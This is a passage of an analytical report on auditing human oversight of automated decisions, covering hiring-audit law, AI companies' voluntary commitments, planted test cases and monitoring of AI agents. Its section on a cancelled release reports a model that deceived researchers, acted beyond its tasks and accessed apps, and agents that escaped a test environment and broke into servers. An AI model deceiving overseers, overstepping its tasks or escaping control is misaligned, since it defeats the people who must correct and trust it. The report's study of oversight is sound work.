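Discussion may have helped in Colorado, where team members had to reach a unanimous decision. But Grimon and Mills could not tell whether larger teams reduced harm more, and they had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams. In Allegheny, a worker made the initial decision and consulted a supervisor about closing flagged cases, so errors could be found without a team meeting.

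Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Some of the reports came with a similar score. Teams paid attention to very high or low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often said the tool relied too heavily on history or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. This independence protects against a faulty tool, but it can also lead a team to dismiss a correct warning. The transcripts can't show whether a score influenced someone who did not mention it.

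Staff in both Allegheny and the Colorado trial also had real authority to disagree with the score, whereas the Polish clerks' authority was mostly formal. In Allegheny, closing a flagged case took extra effort, while investigating an unflagged one did not. This may help explain why workers seemed better at resisting scores that were too low than at resisting false flags, although the small number of false flags makes this uncertain.

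Many Allegheny workers had learned to assess cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers who started later would do as well. If another fault occurred, the county could compare the two groups, provided it assigned them cases in the same way.

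## Checking public promises about AI

The researchers who studied bail courts and child-protection hotlines could use official records, but someone checking a company's promises about AI often has only what the company publishes and what its employees are willing to say. As a result, a company that keeps its promises without publicizing it can look like one that breaks them. This problem affects a New York City law on hiring software and the safety commitments AI developers made to the White House in 2023.

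### Searching for hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which began enforcing the law in July 2023, explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public and notified candidates.

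The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

If the software advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In federal discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is to investigate further if the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 can still comply by publishing the result.

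For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites.

| | Employers | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
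| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues (2025) also found few audits when they collected every public audit report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

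### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues explain why it would be a mistake to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgment, a phrase that DCWP's rules define narrowly. To meet the definition, the employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

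An employer that interviews the ten people with the highest scores therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives more weight to work experience than to the score does not. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the law essentially leaves each company to decide whether it is covered.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", which means that an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations, with different legal consequences:

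| Why nothing turned up | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if its software is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses covered software |
| It had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the software |
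| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires clear posting |

A compliance rate needs a count of the employers that the law covers:

compliance rate = covered employers that published an audit ÷ all covered employers

The compliance rate was 5% if the law covered all 267 employers with openings in the city, and 100% if it covered only the 14 that published audits. The law may not have covered even those 14, because an employer may publish an audit that the law doesn't require. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not apply to its software.

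The researchers also emailed employers to check whether their search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the search had missed. Another used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers in the city had also avoided the tools, even without enforcement. The law may have changed what some employers did without increasing the number of audits found. This does not show that hiring became fairer, because nobody audits the recruiters who replaced the software.

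The definition also lets an employer avoid a bias audit by claiming that its recruiters give other factors more weight than the software's score. But if the recruiters interview the highest scorers every time, much as the Polish clerks accepted nearly every profile, the law does cover the software. The employer's website would look the same in either case, and only logs or observation could show whether the claim is true.

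Outside checks would be more useful if the city required every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. An employer that said nothing would then be in clear violation, and investigators could test a sample of the declarations. Researchers could also submit fictitious applications to find any notices that employers provide only after someone applies. The students in Wright and colleagues' study did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen those notices.

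### The audits that employers published

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it.

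An employer has a reason to withhold a bad audit result. Under Local Law 144, the maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

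The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general. DCWP's rules also let auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The reports omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups.

### Rechecking the city's reviews

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reported on how well DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors tested DCWP's complaint line and its reviews of companies.

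Job seekers can complain through the city's 311 telephone line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place instead of DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consulting firm that advises employers on these audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

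The auditors then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits:

| Reviewer | Possible violations found at the same 32 companies |
|---|---|
| DCWP | 1 |
| State Comptroller | At least 17 |

The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, how companies posted the results, and whether the auditors were independent. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, the department had caught about 6% of them.

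In this recheck, the Comptroller counted potential violations, not confirmed ones, and several could belong to the same company. All 32 companies had also published something, so the recheck provides no evidence about the much larger number of employers with no public audit.

DCWP had its own gap between policy and practice. The auditors found that when it decided whether companies complied, it neither used its formal workbook for these reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have. An outsider who knew only that the workbook existed might have thought the reviews were rigorous.

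The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and use interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to look for violations no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

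Limited resources reasonably explain why the department did few investigations, but its claim about non-compliance is weak. The claim rested on a complaint line that mostly failed in testing and on reviews that missed most of what the Comptroller found. Investigating the 17 potential violations would have taken little work and shown whether the department or the Comptroller was right.

DCWP has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients that November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. These changes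 in capacity and intention don't show whether reviews have improved. The Comptroller could find out by rechecking a new sample of companies and seeing whether the two counts are closer together.

### Scoring AI developers' commitments

The White House commitments were voluntary, so there was no enforcement agency to audit. Seven AI companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

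Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. Their method had four steps:

1. Divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the wording of the commitments.
2. Collect documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.
3. Have two researchers independently score every company on every item, with a source and a quotation to justify each score.
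4. Discuss disagreements as a group and settle on a final score.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The averages for each commitment were:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
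| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The last figure is 17% in the article's summary. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero out of three for protecting model weights in the text but three out of three in the table. Those three yes-or-no judgments moved the average by 6 percentage points. Protecting weights is the weakest commitment with either figure.

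The scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, which is another reason not to read much into small differences. If each had awarded points about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on roughly half by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.5. Wang and colleagues say vague commitments caused much of the disagreement. For instance, scorers could reasonably disagree about what counts as enough to "protect children". Meta got that point for working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

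The highest average is partly an artifact, because companies that make no audio or image models had nothing to label and still received full marks for labeling. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. In the New York study, an employer with no hiring software looked like a possible violator because it had no audit to show. Researchers should report such cases separately, since counting them as either compliant or non-compliant distorts the score.

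### What public documents leave out

A zero in Wang and colleagues' scoring is ambiguous in much the same way as a missing hiring audit. The company may have failed to keep the commitment, kept it without publishing anything, or published something the researchers did not find. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Secrecy is easier to justify for how a company protects its model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. A company has less obvious reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, which works only if people know about it.

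A point is also uncertain, because companies usually received one for describing a practice, whether or not anyone had observed it. In the buyback studies, researchers could compare an announcement with the shares the company later bought. Here the company often supplied both the promise and the evidence of keeping it. Wang and colleagues did reject some of these claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for reporting software flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

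Some items measure substance more closely than others. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned this point. OpenAI had the highest total but did not earn it, so a company can score well overall while missing an important safeguard.

The scores also don't measure the effect of the commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to know what each company did before it signed. The scores describe public evidence from 2024 and may no longer reflect how the companies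 behave.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, suit the kind of company that signs them, and require public evidence, such as a report after six months. A report would reduce the number of zero scores given only because a company published nothing, but the company would still be describing its own conduct. An outside reviewer could check that description without exposing secrets. For example, the reviewer could randomly pick 50 employees with access to a model's weights, check whether each needs that access for their job, and publish only the number who do not.

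### A canceled release as evidence

A company's actions can be more informative than its documents, especially when it gives something up. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Reuters reported that it had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement, particularly on tasks the model would do without human help.

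Any company can publish a safety policy, whether or not it intends to follow it. Giving up a major product is harder to explain if the policy is only for show. The strength of this evidence depends on a ratio:

new odds that the policy binds = old odds × (chance of canceling if it binds ÷ chance of canceling if it doesn't)

Suppose an observer thinks a company's policy is equally likely to be binding or for show. Suppose also that a company with a binding policy would cancel a failing model 80% of the time, and a company with a policy for show would do so 10% of the time. If the company cancels a failing model, the chance that its policy is binding rises from 50% to 89%. But if a company with a policy for show would cancel 60% of the time instead of 10%, for commercial reasons, the chance rises to only 57%.

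OpenAI did have commercial reasons to cancel. According to Gangwar, the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks, which customers were unlikely to want. In July, OpenAI had also revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another incident could have been very expensive. The cancellation may also have cost less than it first appeared, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

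The decision is still evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, which a published policy alone couldn't establish, but it doesn't show how often they do. An outsider hears about a canceled launch but may never hear about a model that narrowly failed and was released anyway, or about a standard that managers relaxed before the test. To measure how consistently the company follows its policy, a reviewer would need every model's results, the standards as they stood before testing, and the decision that followed. If four models failed and the company released three of them, an outsider who heard only about the cancellation would overestimate how closely the company follows its policy.

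### Employees as a source

The company's employees are the people most likely to know about such decisions, but outsiders can sometimes get access. In October 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. Even testers with access, though, depend partly on employees to tell them where to look and what the records mean.

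A dispute at OpenAI the same month is therefore relevant to measurement. Kelvin Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

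The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

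It isn't clear from the public statements who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and employees can sincerely believe they shared only what they should have. But the three also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, outsiders would learn less from employees' silence, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

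Suppose 20 employees know that a team skipped a required test, and each has a 10% chance of telling an outside evaluator. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will speak up. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, the figure falls to 33%. An evaluator who hears nothing therefore has some reason to think the test took place when each employee's chance of reporting is 10%, but much less reason when it is 2%.

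Former employees have less to lose, but their statements are not always specific enough to measure a gap. At a New York City Council hearing that October, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, called the industry's approach to AI development "extremely reckless", according to The Chief. That judgment covers a whole industry, but an evaluator needs to know which step a team skipped and when, so that someone can check the account against a log or another witness.

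Companies could make employees a better source by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. The evaluator should choose whom to interview, speak to them without managers present, and report how many declined. If many refuse, as they did when Ali and colleagues studied AI ethics work, the evaluator should put less trust in the remaining interviews.

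## Which methods can test human oversight of AI

Outsiders checking compliance with New York's hiring law could see only what employers chose to publish. A regulator, a court or an agency's own auditor can demand logs, question staff and add unannounced test cases to the queue. What they should look for depends on what the law requires of the people who review an AI system's output.

### What the rules require

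The EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These include software that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, says overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

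These rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators postponed the start dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management.

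Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. A Dutch regulator's paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes EU guidelines under which an organization cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The paper adds that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

Breaking Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to large fines. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed.

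Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new provisions, in force since February 5, 2026, allow more automated decisions but require safeguards. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, sets five conditions for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

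- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The conditions apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot-checks are not enough.

For the ICO's report *Meaningful human involvement*, employers said that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores before choosing whom to advance, but the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. An auditor therefore has to time the reviews of rejected and advanced candidates separately, since an overall average would hide the difference.

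### Whether people can do what the rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about criminal risk assessments and Allegheny County's child-protection tool. Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably. The policies may then make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

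The survey covers what the policies prescribe, not how well staff perform under them. Other evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Most bail judges in one city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but Allegheny's hotline workers caught many scores that were too low. Green's remedy, which is sound either way, would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it could use the algorithm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

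Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran one of the larger tests. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

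The professionals may still have been careful. Advice to hire one well-qualified man over one well-qualified woman can look reasonable, and the bias may become visible only over hundreds of decisions, so someone who reviews cases one at a time is unlikely to see it. Comparing selection rates for men and women, as New York's bias audits do, is a better test for this kind of error.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, drew a distinction similar to the one between substance and effect in its 2025 paper. The paper calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement is more than a formality and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact. It also helps explain why clerks in Poland's job centers changed so few profiles. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

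### The methods compared

The costs in this table are rough and assume that the auditor already has access:

| Method | What it detects | Access needed | Cost | How to game it | Commonest false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Execution, at best | None | Hours or days | Describe the policy as if it were practice | Treating silence as a violation |
| Fictitious applicants | The outcome of the whole process | An application form, and sometimes permission | Weeks | Spot the test applications and treat them well | Treating equal treatment as proof of careful review |
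| System logs | Execution, and reviews too short to have substance | Time-stamped records | Days | Leave files open, or override at random | Treating a low override rate as rubber-stamping |
| Planted test cases | Substance | The live queue | Weeks | Recognize the tests | Treating success on easy errors as success on real ones |
| Blind second review | Substance, and errors left after review | Complete case files | Hundreds of staff hours | Tidy the files first | Counting honest disagreement as error |
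| Observation and interviews | Substance, and reasons for a gap | Offices and staff | Weeks or months | Perform for the visitor | Mistaking a performance for ordinary work |
| Quasi-experiments | Effect | Records of what reviewers saw and what happened later | Weeks or months | Withhold or alter the records | Mistaking differences between cases for an effect |
| Randomized changes | Effect | Control over how cases are assigned | Months | Treat both groups alike | Taking an unchanged average to mean that nothing changed |

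The buyback method can test human oversight when a policy sets a numerical requirement, such as a review of every denial. But few agencies publish how many denials their staff reviewed, whereas American companies must report their share purchases. The human rights research also suggests that an auditor comparing scores over time should apply the same criteria to both years. Otherwise, an office could score worse under the UK's 2026 criteria than it did in 2024 without having changed anything.

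Regulators could also inspect offices in random order, as the UN did with its human rights reviews, and compare inspected offices with those not yet inspected. They should expect to see mainly changes that a manager can make quickly.

The main lesson from Gujarat, that an organization should not choose or pay its own auditor, applies to AI oversight almost unchanged. Back-checks apply less well, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent caseworkers may honestly disagree about whether someone qualifies for a benefit. If independent reviewers disagree with each other in 6% of cases, disagreement with the original caseworker in 8% of cases is weak evidence of a problem.

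Fictitious applicants work well for testing hiring. For benefits, a false claim could be illegal without the agency's consent, and researchers could not tell from the result whether the software or the caseworker had made the mistake. Observers see less when a caseworker reads a screen than when someone in a mine ignores a safety rule. They can ask the caseworker right after a case what he or she checked, but if they ask after every case, caseworkers will start preparing answers.

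Quasi-experiments require few resources, but nobody can schedule one. An agency can at most store what its reviewers see, as Allegheny County did, in case a fault occurs.

### Planted test cases

Airport security has long used planted test cases. Threat Image Projection software adds a realistic image of a weapon or other threat to the X-ray of a bag. Screeners do not know when this will happen, and they learn right away whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends using planted test cases with people who oversee automated decisions, because attention tends to fade when real errors are rare.

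Immediate feedback is good for training but complicates measurement, because screeners improve during the test. An auditor who wants to know how well people normally work should hold back the results until the end.

At the welfare agency, a planted case would be a fictitious claim that the software appears to have wrongly denied. The arithmetic is the same as for a fieldworker looking for skipped reviews. If a reviewer catches 5% of such errors, each independently of the others, the probability of missing all of 59 planted errors is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. An auditor whose reviewer misses all 59 can reject a detection rate of 5% or more at the 95% confidence level. Five planted errors are enough to reject a detection rate of 50% or more, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all five only about 3% of the time.

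The auditor should plant correct denials as well as wrong ones, because a caseworker who reverses every denial would catch every error. A caseworker who reverses 30% of each is not telling them apart.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends testing staff without the software. If caseworkers judge most files correctly on their own but get the same files wrong when the software recommends a denial, the recommendation is probably misleading them. If they do badly both times, they may lack training or information.

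The checklist allows planted cases only where they don't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. An auditor should never put a false recommendation on a real person's file, and the software must block any letter or payment that a fictitious file would trigger. Even with these safeguards, reviewing 120 planted files at 10 minutes each takes 20 hours of staff time away from real applicants, so the agency should pay for extra hours.

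Reviewers may also recognize the tests. A caseworker who looks up a fictitious applicant in the tax database and finds nothing will know the case is a test, and may tell colleagues. The auditor can add matching records to a test copy of each database, and afterwards ask staff to guess which cases were planted. If they guess better than chance, the measured detection rate is probably too high.

Rare errors cause another problem, because the auditor has to decide how many errors of each kind to plant. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of income errors but 10% of cases where the software has confused two people. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 50%. If confused identities make up 2% of real errors and income errors make up the rest, the true rate is about 88%. The auditor should report the rate for each kind separately, since the rare error may do the most damage. Planted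 cases also cannot measure how well people catch errors that the auditor did not think of.

### A sample audit of a benefits office

Suppose the welfare agency's software issues 1,000 denials a month and five caseworkers must review each one before the letter goes out. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Examine three months of logs. A letter that went out before its review is a gap in execution. A review shorter than the fastest competent person needs is a gap in substance. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends recording the reason for every override, which would also show whether staff paste in the same reason each time.
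2. Plant 60 wrong denials and 60 correct ones over two months. Before starting, the agency should state the detection rate its policy assumes. If that is 90% and caseworkers catch 45 of the 60 errors (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 86%), there is a gap.
3. Arrange a blind second review of one month's decisions from before the test. Independent reviewers judge all the reversed denials and a random 300 of the upheld ones, without seeing the software's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. There is a gap if they find more errors among the upheld denials than the policy allows, after accounting for how often they disagree with each other.
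4. Observe the office for a few weeks, including the days before a deadline. The signs of ceremony described earlier are a useful guide. There is a gap if caseworkers notice errors but lack the time or authority to correct them.
5. Give a random half of new denials a longer review, or introduce it at different offices in random order. If it leaves fewer wrong decisions, the usual review was falling short. If it changes nothing, more time is not the answer, and the caseworkers may lack the information they need.

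The logs come first because they take little effort to check and may answer the question. If most letters go out before anyone opens the file, there is little point in planting test cases. Observation comes after the planted cases because an observer's presence would put everyone on alert.

The steps are more useful together because they allow an estimate of the share of the software's errors that caseworkers catch. Suppose caseworkers reversed 50 of that month's 1,000 denials, and the second reviewers agree with 40 of the reversals. They also find that 24 of the 300 sampled upheld denials (8%) were wrong, which implies about 76 errors among all 950. The software therefore made about 116 errors, and caseworkers caught 40 of them, or 34%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 28% and 46%.

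That is far below the 75% from the planted cases. Either caseworkers recognized the tests or the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones. An auditor who stopped after step 2 would have greatly overestimated the quality of the review.

The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of logs, such as 10%, but the number of cases sampled matters more than the share. Ten percent of 300 decisions is 30, too few for a precise estimate, while 10% of 100,000 is 10,000, far more than most audits need.

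The experiment in step 5 adds to the usual review instead of removing it, because withholding a legally required check could harm applicants. With 600 denials in each group, the experiment could detect a fall in wrong decisions from 8.6% to 4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: about 2 to 7 percentage points), but not a fall of 1 point.

### Randomizing in a working institution

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptable way to experiment on real decisions, which managers may object they can't do. The researchers wanted to know whether a better score would improve an applicant's chances at a selective American university, but showing admissions officers a deliberately low score would have been unethical.

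They instead built two similarly accurate models from slightly different past data. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Neither model was known to be worse, and every applicant still received the normal review. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of applicants.

Among those applicants, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so the data do not rule out a relative increase of about a quarter.

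The experiment measures the score's influence on decisions, not the quality of the review, since officers who ignored the score would produce the same result. A benefits office could copy the design if it had two equally good versions of its software, but it would still need second reviews or planted cases to learn whether its staff catch errors.

### When AI agents act faster than people can read

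An AI agent that sends emails, changes records and makes payments may take far more actions than anyone can check. In October 2026 the ICO warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). It also asked businesses for evidence of how they manage agents (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

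Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take 167 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. Reading a random 2% would take just over three hours. If 10 of the day's actions were harmful, the sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one. If a fault caused 10 harmful actions every day for 20 days, the chance of sampling at least one would rise to 98%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find persistent faults, but it is unlikely to stop a single disaster.

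As the EDPS points out, sampling also finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. A company can reduce this problem by holding actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, until a person approves them. If 1% of actions are held, reviewing those 200 at five minutes each would occupy about two people. The auditor should also sample the actions that went through without approval, in case the agent classified a risky one as routine.

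When an agent makes significant decisions about people, having humans review only a sample of them does not satisfy the UK's draft guidance, because the other decisions have no human involvement. The organization would then have to follow the rules for automated decisions. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that these rules let people ask for a human to review a decision afterwards, and that this review cannot be a token one either. An auditor can test it in the same way as a review done beforehand.

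Companies may also use a second AI system to monitor the agent and pass suspicious actions to a person. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and the person recognizes 70% of those, together they catch 63%. Testing only the person would miss the harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag, so testers should send planted actions through the monitor first, in a form that cannot be carried out.

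Checking a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag is much less effective when failures are rare. If the monitor missed 2 harmful actions among 19,700, a sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Planted actions can also mislead, because if the same model runs the agent, the monitor and the program that writes the tests, all three may have the same blind spot. People or a different model should therefore write some of the tests.

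Auditors can compare some decisions with evidence that neither the agent nor its reviewers produced. This is more useful than adding another reviewer to check the existing ones, because each new reviewer would also need checking. If the agent's log records a refund and the reviewer has approved it, the auditor can ask the customer's bank whether the money arrived.
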